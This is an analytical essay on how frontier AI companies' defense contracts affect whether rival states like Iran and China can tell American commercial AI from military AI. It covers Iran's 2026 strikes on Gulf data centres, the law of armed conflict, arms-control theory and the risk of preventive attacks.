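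By then both sides were attacking data centres. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on March 5. On the day Tasnim published its list, a strike hit a Tehran data centre linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the IRGC and the Iranian army. SMEX, a digital rights group, quotes Tasnim as warning that Iran's legitimate targets were expanding as the conflict became an "infrastructure war". The list was therefore at least partly a response to attacks on Iran's infrastructure.

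On March 31, the IRGC threatened 18 companies in its own name. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) lists them as Cisco, HP, Intel, Oracle, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Nvidia, JPMorgan, Tesla, GE, Spire Solution, Boeing and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. The IRGC called American technology and AI companies the main element "in designing and tracking assassination targets". It said that from 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day, it would destroy one company facility "for every assassination in Iran". It told employees to leave their workplaces and anyone living within a kilometre to evacuate.

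Israeli strikes had by then killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other senior figures. American officials had spoken openly about using AI in the campaign. The IRGC therefore had some basis for linking American software to the killings, but it offered no evidence about what most of the 18 companies had done.

Iran's next target, Amazon, was not on the new list. Around April 1, a fire broke out at a company's facility in Bahrain after what the country's interior ministry called an Iranian attack. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the attack had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). The IRGC called the strike its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms (China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). It also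 claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the Dubai government denied this (Tom's Hardware, *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*).

### The threat to Stargate and the end of AWS in Bahrain

On April 3 an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video with satellite images of Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that Iran threatened to strike if the United States bombed Iranian power stations and desalination plants, as President Trump had threatened to do.

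The condition is more informative than the video because it shows that Iran was threatening the campus to protect its own civilian infrastructure. Iran did not demand that OpenAI give up its Pentagon contract, and giving it up would not have met the condition.

A ceasefire followed within days and lasted until July. When the fighting resumed, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). The IRGC again said it was retaliating, this time for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin (w.media, 2026, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*).

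In September AWS gave up on restoring the Bahrain region and one of its three Emirati zones. It had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had not already moved out of Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain covered several zones. The March 1 strike had impaired only one zone there, so later attacks probably caused much of the other damage, even if the IRGC exaggerated them.

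### Why Iran chose these targets

The IRGC's March 31 target list named Google and Meta, which build frontier models, as well as a bank and a maker of electric cars. It left out Anthropic and OpenAI, although press reports had connected Claude to the bombing campaign within days and OpenAI had signed its agreement for classified networks the day before the war. Those two companies should have come first if Iran had chosen its targets by who supplied the American military with frontier models.

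The IRGC's target list included Boeing, which makes fighter aircraft, and GE, which makes military jet engines, but also JPMorgan and Tesla, which are harder to explain as arms suppliers. The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) suggests that the IRGC chose targets broadly to create as much economic pressure as possible. It also suggests that G42's inclusion is a sign that Iran saw the Gulf states' own AI ambitions as a threat.

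Iran also targeted companies outside the technology sector. Two days before it issued the list, the IRGC said it had attacked two factories in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that it linked to American military and aerospace industries, according to Tasnim News Agency (2026).

RUSI offers three explanations for the March 1 strikes, which could all be true. The strikes harmed Gulf states that had spent heavily to attract American technology companies, as well as the companies whose shares drive the American stock market. They might have disrupted military computing or revealed something about it. They also made ordinary people feel the war when their bank cards stopped working. But RUSI thinks it "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the buildings it hit, so Iran could not have counted on the military effect.

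The sites were also easy to attack. Data centres depend on cooling units and generators that often stand in the open, and disabling enough of the cooling can shut down a building without a hit on the servers. Iran could reach a commercial data centre hosting banking apps just across the Gulf, but not the computing it had most reason to destroy. The Intercept places Microsoft's cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon in Iowa and Virginia, far beyond the range of Iranian drones.

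Military use was still part of the explanation. AWS hosts Maven Smart System, the targeting software used in the campaign, and Iran attacked Amazon more often than any other company. Iran could also have made a similar economic point by hitting the data centres of Alibaba, a Chinese company with a smaller presence in the region. It chose American ones, though it may have done so simply because they were American.

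The war did not show whether Iran would spare a large American cloud company with no military customers, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all share the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Anthropic's absence from the list is also weak evidence of how much military ties mattered to Iran. The company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms might have counted in its favour, but it also rents computing from Amazon and others, so an attack aimed at Claude would probably hit another company's building.

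Iran's conduct therefore shows that a hostile state will attack American technology companies and cite military AI as the reason. It is much weaker evidence that the companies' military AI work caused the attacks. That work did make Iran's accusation easier to believe, which could help a government justify such strikes to its own people and to neutral countries.

### When a data centre becomes a military objective

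The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives, which armies may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines both terms. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, but lawyers regard the definitions as customary law that binds every state.

An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying, capturing or neutralising it "offers a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, explains how this test applies to cloud computing. "Use" means what the building does now, and "purpose" means what it will do in future.

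A data centre is a military objective if five of every hundred servers rank targets for an air force, even if the other 95 run a bank. Those five servers contribute to military action, and destroying them would give the attacker a definite advantage by slowing the air force down.

The air force might keep a copy of its software in another city and switch to it at once. UNIDIR and Just Security agree that the building would still be a military objective. But Just Security points out that the attacker would gain less, which affects the next legal test, proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take every feasible precaution to limit that harm, for example by breaking into the five servers remotely instead of bombing the building.

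A military contract is not enough to make a company's buildings lawful targets. According to Just Security, Amazon's business relationship with the Pentagon does not matter, because the particular building has to serve the military. Most of the offices on Tasnim's list would not meet that requirement.

Having trained a model in the past does not make a data centre a military target either, but training one now might. The Intercept gives the example of an Amazon data centre in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped to build Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told the publication that such a building could become a target while it was training a model for military operations, for instance by improving how the model classifies objects, and could become civilian again when that work finished. A foreign air force could not track these changes from outside, and perhaps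 only Amazon and its customer could.

An attacker who is unsure whether an object is civilian is supposed to treat it as civilian and settle the question before attacking. If Iran really struck the data centres to "identify" what the centres did, it attacked to answer a question it should have settled beforehand.

### How lawyers have judged the strikes

Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers of Queen's University Belfast think the Iranian strikes were likely war crimes. They found no indication that the Emirati and Bahraini sites were used for military work. They argue that even if the sites were, a drone cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, which may make the attack indiscriminate.

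Klonowska and Schmitt agree that the strikes broke the law if the buildings had no current or planned military use, but think there is too little public information for a final judgement. The United States generally requires cloud companies to keep Pentagon data inside the country or on Pentagon premises, so the most sensitive work was probably done elsewhere. But a military that needs quick answers from an AI model has a reason to run it close to the fighting, because signals take time to travel.

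The deeper disagreement is about shared buildings. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that under the dominant view the whole building can become a military objective once part of it contributes to military action. The United States and Israel go further and don't count damage to the building's civilian parts when judging proportionality if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count that damage. In the example above, damage to the bank's 95 servers could make the attack unlawful under the Red Cross's view, but the United States would not count it.

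The American view presumably suited the United States when its own forces were doing the bombing, but an enemy can apply the same rule to American companies, which run much of the world's cloud computing.

Lawyers have not settled how to count lost services either. Most agree that mere inconvenience, such as a shopper in Dubai being unable to use a banking app, does not count. A patient's death caused by a hospital losing its records would count if the attacker could have foreseen it. Few attackers could foresee such a death, because cloud companies do not publish which customers use which building.

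The IRGC's promise to target one facility for every assassination sounds like a threat of reprisal, a normally unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. According to a legal primer in Just Security, reprisals must meet strict conditions, including that the state has tried everything else and that its response is proportionate, and it is doubtful that any party to the war has met them.

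On the public evidence, the March 1 strikes were probably unlawful regardless of how shared buildings should be treated, because Iran seems not to have known that the military was using these buildings.

### Separate buildings or stronger protection

Governments also have a duty to protect their own civilians from attack, and Moffet and Travers argue that this requires them to keep military and civilian computing in separate buildings. They compare the current mix to putting a munitions factory in a residential area. Just Security agrees that separation would help, but notes that the law requires only what is feasible, and some militaries say they need capacity that only big commercial providers can offer.

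Militaries can keep their computing separate from civilian services. South Korea built a separate defence data centre, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were not affected. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained data centres that can be moved to remote places. A military that has to share data centres with civilians could at least avoid those that hold medical or banking records.

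Separation would help against an attacker who wanted to obey the law and could tell the buildings apart, but it would have done little against one who wanted to frighten investors.

Emily Harding of CSIS proposes deterrence instead. She wants the United States to announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country itself, without naming the companies. This might well make Iran more careful, but it would also show every other rival that the American government considers these companies part of its national defence. Governments have long protected merchant ships without making them part of the military, but the comparison is weaker for AI companies that help choose targets, which most merchant ships did not do.

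### China's two ministries

The Chinese government's criticism in March 2026 concerned two reports about the Pentagon. According to the first, the Pentagon was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies to automatically search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for weaknesses it could exploit in a conflict.

Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure since before AI was developed. She added that the American government "even asks major tech companies to directly serve" its geopolitical and military aims (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). She said China would protect its networks "with all measures necessary" but did not specify the measures.

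Mao complained about the companies' work but held the government that had asked for it responsible. The exchange is also a small example of the security dilemma. A person familiar with the Pentagon's position had justified the plan as a response to China's actions and its "lack of guardrails". A Chinese official could now use that plan to justify more Chinese cyber operations.

On March 11 Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's Defense Ministry, responded to reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted access to companies' AI. Jiang said that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies would weaken ethical restraint and accountability in war and risk "technological runaway", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He warned that the world of the *Terminator* films "could one day come true" and called for human control over all relevant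 weapons.

Jiang's warning is closer to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons than to anything the IRGC said. He objected to what the American military might do with the technology and did not call the companies legitimate targets. He spoke for a government that competes with the United States in military AI and wants other countries' support for its proposals at the United Nations. Both ministries had good reason to make these criticisms, whatever their military planners thought of OpenAI or Google.

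### A reading from Fudan University

Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (June 2026), by the Chinese academic Zhang Aoran, gives a much more detailed account of how commercial models reached American classified networks. It relies mostly on Pentagon announcements and Western press reports, which were evidently enough to reconstruct much of the story.

Zhang's article describes an agreement, reported in April, that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but Google cannot veto a lawful operational decision. Zhang concludes that companies' published principles may not become "verifiable constraints" on classified networks. In Zhang's view, the May agreements with eight suppliers weakened those principles further.

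Once a contractor has built a company's model into a classified system, Zhang writes, foreign states have "few mechanisms to verify" what it does there. A model may also influence the use of force even if no one bought it as a weapon.

Zhang presents this mainly as an accountability problem and proposes keeping records of which version of a model the military used, what data the model received, what it recommended, how people reviewed the recommendation and who authorised the action. Such records would help American investigators after a mistaken strike, but they would reassure China only if the United States agreed to share them, which is hard to imagine.

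The tone is restrained. Zhang declines to blame AI for the missile strike on the school in Minab, and says both China and the United States face risks of error and escalation. This is one scholar's analysis and does not establish what the Chinese government believes.

### Criticism and military planning

Military planners could come to regard American AI companies as part of the American armed forces without announcing it. They might add data centres to target lists, rehearse attacks on cloud providers, or buy tools for breaking into a particular company's systems. Evidence of such changes could appear in the journals, textbooks, accounts of exercises and procurement notices of China's military, the PLA. The two ministries' remarks and Zhang's article do not describe any such change.

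Zhang does cite some procurement evidence. In April 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an analysis of 2,857 AI-related contracts the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes were still important suppliers, but less traditional vendors had a growing role.

These contracts are better evidence of what the PLA was doing than a press conference, but the PLA signed them before the events of 2026, so they cannot show how it reacted. They also cover only what the PLA buys and don't indicate whom it would attack. They do suggest that American analysts face a similar problem, since some of the Chinese companies selling AI to the PLA are not traditional arms suppliers. Chinese military researchers had also already adapted Meta's Llama for their own use.

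PLA publications would also need careful reading, because an officer who argues in a journal for striking American data centres may be describing settled policy or trying to persuade superiors who disagree. Contracts for 2026 would be stronger evidence, particularly if the PLA was paying for ways to disable commercial cloud systems.

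## Can a rival still tell commercial AI from military AI?

Neither Iran's strikes nor China's statements settle whether a careful rival has good reason to treat American commercial AI as part of the American military. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. A rival cannot inspect how the American military uses commercial models, so it relies on visible signs.
2. Before 2024 there were visible signs that the leading AI companies were separate from the military.
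3. The companies and the Pentagon have since removed or weakened every one of those signs.
4. The same general-purpose models serve civilian and military users.
5. A rival therefore has to count American commercial progress in AI as military progress.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) comes close to this conclusion. It claims that "every advance in civilian AI capabilities also enhances military potential", and that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI would be extremely difficult.

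The premises are all partly true, but they support only a weaker conclusion. A rival can estimate from commercial progress what the American military could be using within months, which is not the same as what the military can do today. The companies' choices are also only part of the reason.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) tries to explain why states limit some weapons by treaty and not others. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so calling a technology "dual use" does little to explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe split dual use into two properties, distinguishability and integration.

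Distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian use, depends on whether the military version differs from the civilian one in appearance, development or pattern of deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. Warships are highly distinguishable because they have heavy guns and armour, and a shipyard needs a lot of time to turn a freighter into one.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Nuclear technology has low integration because the armed forces use it for a few missions and the economy uses it mainly to generate electricity. Aircraft have high integration, with dozens of uses in both.

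If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely to catch a state cheating on a treaty. If a technology is highly integrated, close inspection reveals secrets about much else. A rival would learn almost nothing about the host's tanks by inspecting a nuclear power station, but inspecting a drone factory could expose the production base for many other weapons. When a technology has both properties, a treaty needs intrusive inspections that states cannot safely allow, a situation Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

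They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Five fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. States agreed a treaty on only one of them, biological weapons, and that treaty has no verification provisions.

Civilian and military uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in underground silos and launching ever larger space rockets from well-known sites above ground. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and negotiators stopped demanding inspections. Civilian and military satellite technology,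 however, became harder to distinguish. In the 1978 and 1979 talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

At the end of the article, Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will be in the dead zone too. They expect that any clues to a system's military use will lie deep in its code, and that both the commercial and military sectors will adopt AI very widely. This prediction extends the theory beyond their evidence, because their data leave out technologies that improve weapons but are not weapons themselves, such as electricity. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman apply the same framework and also conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

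The companies' moves since 2024 have mostly changed how far language models are integrated into military work. Military and civilian models were already hard to tell apart in 2023, when a general and a student could use the same one. But the military's known use of them has since grown from a few experiments to include targeting software, classified networks and an office portal with more than a million users.

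A rival's ability to tell commercial AI from military AI changed less. The companies dropped their published bans, which had at least separated commercial customers from military ones. Commercial models also became faster to convert to military use. Once Palantir had connected Maven to commercial models, the Pentagon could replace Claude with competitors' models in about six months.

Frontier AI companies' defense work since 2024 has probably made an inspection treaty harder to reach. In 2023, language models had wide civilian use but few known military uses. Vaynman and Volpe's data include two technologies with that profile, and states accepted intrusive inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. A treaty on military language models was therefore unlikely even then. Now an inspector who examined one model's work for the Pentagon might learn about targeting, logistics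 and war plans all at once, and it is hard to imagine any American government allowing that.

### What a rival can find out

A rival can test the commercial and open models, but it cannot see what officers ask a model to do on a classified network.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI verification with nuclear treaties, whose inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet offer evidence that their whole field would accept. Even with perfect methods, a rival could not tell whether a general-purpose model is commercial or military, because its parameters do not record who has used it.

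Governments can also use spies to look for military AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes chips that could prove how their owners use them, concedes that many states may trust their intelligence services to find all the relevant military facilities, in which case they would not need to verify civilian computing. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judges that American security is probably too weak to stop China from tracking technical developments inside American AI projects.

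If these judgements are right, a rival relies on public signs less than the argument assumes. A stolen test result shows how good a model is, but to learn whether a headquarters uses that model to write menus or rank targets, a spy would have to get into the headquarters' own network, which is much better guarded than most companies' networks.

### Which signs a rival has lost

A rival could see less separation in 2023 than the argument implies. Only two of the four signs described at the start were reasonably strong: OpenAI's and Meta's published bans on military use, and the lack of any confirmed military deployment.

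Not every sign has weakened since 2023. Separate military products now exist, including Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil, whereas none did then. They are weak evidence of separation, though, because they seem to be close relatives of the public models.

Commercial AI no longer appears to be free of military use, and this is the most important loss for a rival trying to tell the two apart. The Pentagon's sworn statement that Grok supports targeting is direct evidence of how one customer uses commercial AI, whereas a ban was only a promise about what customers would do.

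*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that a company's choice of partners, "such as the Department of Defense", affects how other states perceive its intentions. The paper recommends clear policies on military and civilian deployment. Hickey worked at OpenAI and published the paper six months after the company deleted its ban on military use. OpenAI has since published such policies, but the exceptions it grants and most of its classified contract remain secret.

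### How much a published ban was worth

An example with invented numbers shows when a rival can learn something from a ban. Suppose the rival gives even odds that a company serves the military. Of 100 such companies, 50 would serve the military.

Suppose that 50 of 100 AI companies serve the military, and that 20% of those 50 would publish a ban on military use anyway, compared with 80% of the others. Then 50 companies would have a ban, and 10 of them would serve the military. Seeing a ban would therefore lower a rival's estimate of the chance that a company serves the military from 50% to 20%.

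Suppose instead that 70% of the companies serving the military also publish a ban, perhaps because they sell through a reseller or make private exceptions. Then 35 companies that serve the military would have a ban, as would the same 40 that don't. A rival that sees a ban could lower its estimate of the chance that the company serves the military only to 35 out of 75, or about 47%.

| Share of companies serving the military that would publish a ban | Rival's estimate if it sees a ban | Rival's estimate if it sees none |
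|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 70% | 47% | 60% |

If the company later withdraws its ban, and the rival treats it like any other company without one, the estimate rises from 20% to 80% in the first case but only from 47% to 60% in the second. The second rise is smaller because nearly every company would publish such a ban, so having one gave the rival little reassurance.

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. But the situation in 2023 was probably closer to the second case, because Microsoft was already offering OpenAI's models to the government despite OpenAI's ban.

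A rival would also notice when a company withdraws a ban on military use, because the company has little reason to do so unless it wants the customers the ban excluded. Soon after OpenAI deleted its ban, it explained that it wanted to do some national security work. A foreign analyst would have learned more from that explanation than from the old policy.

Political scientists call a signal costly when sending it requires a sacrifice that would deter those who don't mean it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use this idea to ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty they identify is that intentions change, so even a sincere promise may not last. Companies' intentions can change too, and a rival that watched several of them loosen their rules in quick succession would trust any new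 ban less than the old ones.

### The same model, but not always the same progress

It is nearly true that one model serves both commercial and military customers, even allowing for the government editions. Hickey looks for ways outsiders could tell civilian from military models at each stage, from the data and chips used in training to how customers use the finished system. The algorithms are the hardest to tell apart. Computing power looks the most promising, but the machines that run climate models can also run military simulations.

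Some commercial improvements in AI matter much more to armed forces than others. A better ability to find flaws in software matters a great deal, but a rival military has little reason to worry if a company makes its chatbot more patient with children learning fractions.

A military benefits from a better model only if it connects the model to its data, trains people to use it, and has weapons to act on the results. Maven had already made targeting much faster before Palantir connected Claude to it.

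Vaynman and Volpe also put motor vehicles in the dead zone. Armies depend on trucks, and civilian factories can build them. But nobody regards each new truck model as a step in an arms race, because a somewhat better truck will not decide a war. Rivals take commercial AI more seriously because they fear that a lead in it might decide one. That fear comes from what people expect of the technology, so it would exist even if every AI company refused to work with the Pentagon.

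### A government can compel its companies anyway

A sceptic might say that commercial and military AI were never really separate, because a government that needs a company's technology can usually find a way to take it. Hegseth, for example, threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. A rival that shares this view would never have relied on a company's usage policy.

There is evidence that some Chinese analysts thought this way. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. AlphaGo played those matches years before any developer sold a language model to the Pentagon.

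American analysts reason about China in much the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases open models that anyone can download. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* says the Chinese military's adoption of them was "only ever a matter of time", given China's policy of combining military and civilian development. It also found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the military. In CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, almost three-quarters of 338 suppliers of AI to the Chinese military reported no state ownership. Americans who conclude from such figures that private Chinese companies are part of China's military effort have little basis for objecting when Beijing concludes the same about OpenAI.

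Separation was never a guarantee, but compelling a company is slow and hard to hide. The government has to issue an order, the company may sue, and engineers may resign. The model then has to pass security checks before it can run on a classified network. Anthropic was willing, and its Top Secret clearance alone still took 18 months of vetting. Vaynman and Volpe count the speed of conversion as part of distinguishability because a slow conversion gives other states a chance to notice it.

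In 2023 a rival could expect some warning before the American military made heavy use of an unwilling company's best model. By late 2026 the rival had lost most of that warning time, because several companies had agreed to supply their models to classified networks and both company and Pentagon staff had practice installing them.

### Separate editions, separate networks and small contracts

The military side of these companies still looks small and separate in some respects. Even the full $200 million ceiling of Anthropic's 2025 agreement would be only about 1% of the $18 billion or more in revenue the company was on track for in 2026. Anthropic could lose the contract with little effect on its revenue, while a missile maker might not survive losing the Pentagon as a customer.

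But revenue shows only how much the company needs the Pentagon, and doesn't measure how much the Pentagon gains from a model that others have already paid to develop. The contract's value also understates the government's influence, since Anthropic estimated that the government's measures against it in 2026 could cost it several billion dollars in revenue, many times the contract's ceiling.

Separate networks are a better sign of military AI. Vaynman and Volpe point out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that running military AI on isolated networks with distinct hardware could leave traces outsiders can detect. They compare this to the missile silos of the 1970s, which visibly distinguished missiles from space rockets even though both came from the same technology.

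Such traces would help a rival identify which buildings are military. Iran could have used them in March 2026, if it cared whether a building was military. They would help much less in predicting how good American military AI will be next year. A space rocket on its pad could not quickly replace a missile in a silo, but a commercial AI model on sale to the public this month can be on a classified network a few months later. The rival therefore has to watch both commercial and military models.

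Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry verifiable digital watermarks, run on specialised chips, or explain their decisions in terms people can understand. Companies might join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

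A watermark would identify the systems that carry it but would not show that a military used only marked systems. A military with something to hide would run an unmarked commercial model. To catch this, the cartel would need to audit military networks, which again raises the problem of exposing secrets that Vaynman and Volpe described in 2023. They accept that such a cartel could work only if no member could gain much by cheating or keep a secret lead for long. The Pentagon would also have to give up much of what it likes about commercial models, which is that companies have already built them and keep improving them.

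*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) suggests that institutions commit to separating their civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding. Outsiders could then observe a real difference between the two. However, institutions would have to pay for many things twice, and the leading American companies have been moving in the opposite direction.

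### Open dealing and secret dealing

A rival might be less alarmed by publicly announced contracts than by secret ones it discovers. In this view, the bans of 2023 encouraged suspicion because a foreign analyst could never be sure that companies weren't doing military work in secret. The announcements since then at least give governments some facts to discuss.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives this some support in Kreps and colleagues' volume. She argues that the main danger on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) is a long period in which states misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. If so, a faster, more open race might be safer than a slow, opaque one. In the same volume, Miles Brundage replies in effect that racing itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety.

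Vaynman and Volpe offer a historical case for openness. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. But they also saw an advantage in inspections, which would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb and so give it less reason to attack.

That kind of openness worked because the inspectors would find no bomb. When the Pentagon announces that eight companies will supply its classified networks, it confirms what a rival feared. Disclosure still helps somewhat, because a rival that knows of eight suppliers may put less effort into guessing at others, and a government would look worse if it were caught hiding such contracts. Openness also lets outsiders correct exaggerations, such as the idea that Claude chose the targets in Iran.

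However, the United States is only partly open about this work. The public knows the suppliers' names and the phrase "lawful operational use", but the government has redacted much of the contracts and has said little about what the models do. A rival can therefore be sure that the military uses commercial AI but cannot rule out the uses it most fears.

### Rivals may judge capability instead of labels

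The strongest objection is that none of these signs matters much, because states prepare for what their rivals can do. On this view, China would worry about a powerful American model regardless of its developer's rules on military use, its defense contracts or its chief executive's views on war. IAPS advises treating China as a competent observer whose beliefs about American AI will usually be close to the truth. It adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Iran's choice of targets partly fits this objection, since it named Google, Meta and Tesla but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

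If rivals judge by capability, they have been counting commercial progress as military potential all along, so the argument's conclusion can still hold. But this objection weakens the claim that the companies caused them to do so by withdrawing their bans and signing contracts.

However, a model's military capability is hard to separate entirely from its label as commercial or military. What a military can do with a model depends on whether it has the model, has connected it to its data and has practised with it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state that can't measure a capability directly has to rely on other clues, such as a company's contracts.

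The companies' military work has probably had a modest effect on how rivals see commercial AI. It removed rivals' warning time and some of the doubts that had reassured them. The larger cause is the technology itself, which would be useful to armies whatever its makers said about military work.

### Pressure for preventive attack

A rival that counted all American commercial progress as military progress could see a product launch as the deployment of a new weapon. States launch preventive attacks because they expect to be in a weaker position later, so such a rival would have a reason to slow American commercial progress, and civilian data centres, chip factories and researchers would be the obvious first targets.

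Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects states to behave roughly like this. Wang ran Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama, at the time. In their account, a state that fears a rival's AI monopoly would begin with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, for example by having hackers spoil a training run. Finally, it could attack data centres, which nobody can currently defend from hypersonic missiles if they are above ground. They think the threat of these responses would discourage any country from trying to dominate, much as nuclear weapons discourage nuclear war.

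*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement and notes that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work. Losing the distinction between commercial and military AI could do real harm here, because a state that cannot tell them apart has to threaten every large training run or guess which ones matter.

The case against expecting such attacks is strong, at least for open ones between the United States and China. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. AI progress also comes in many small steps, so there is no obvious moment to strike. He thinks threatening to strike would create a "hair-trigger balance", and proposes that both countries make their own AI industries harder to damage and promise not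 to attack each other's. By his reading, Chinese experts do not see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also judge the probability of preventive war to be low. They add that a state is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If so, those catching up with the leader would be in more danger, which could mean Chinese companies more than American ones.

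Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt even if it feared a decisive American advantage: whether AI can provide one, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy other states. The companies' contracts provide a little evidence about the second and third but none about the first. A state would need to be fairly sure of all three before risking a nuclear war.

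Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres are not a counterexample, because Iran was already under bombardment when it launched them and was not trying to prevent the development of a future American model.

Covert attacks are more plausible than large ones. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller expects states to be able to deter large attacks, because the victim would know who was responsible and could retaliate. Hacking, bribery and sabotage are cheaper and easier to deny. AI companies would face some of these attacks even without military customers, because their models are worth stealing. Supplying the military gives foreign intelligence services another reason to break in, and perhaps to damage what they find rather than only copy it.

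Mueller advises a country in the lead not to oversell what its AI can do in war, because stability depends on what rivals believe. He doubts that the American government could do much to prevent this, because the companies need to raise money and have strong incentives to talk up their products. In June 2026 the government itself oversold AI when it credited Grok in court with the efficiency of the first strikes on Iran.
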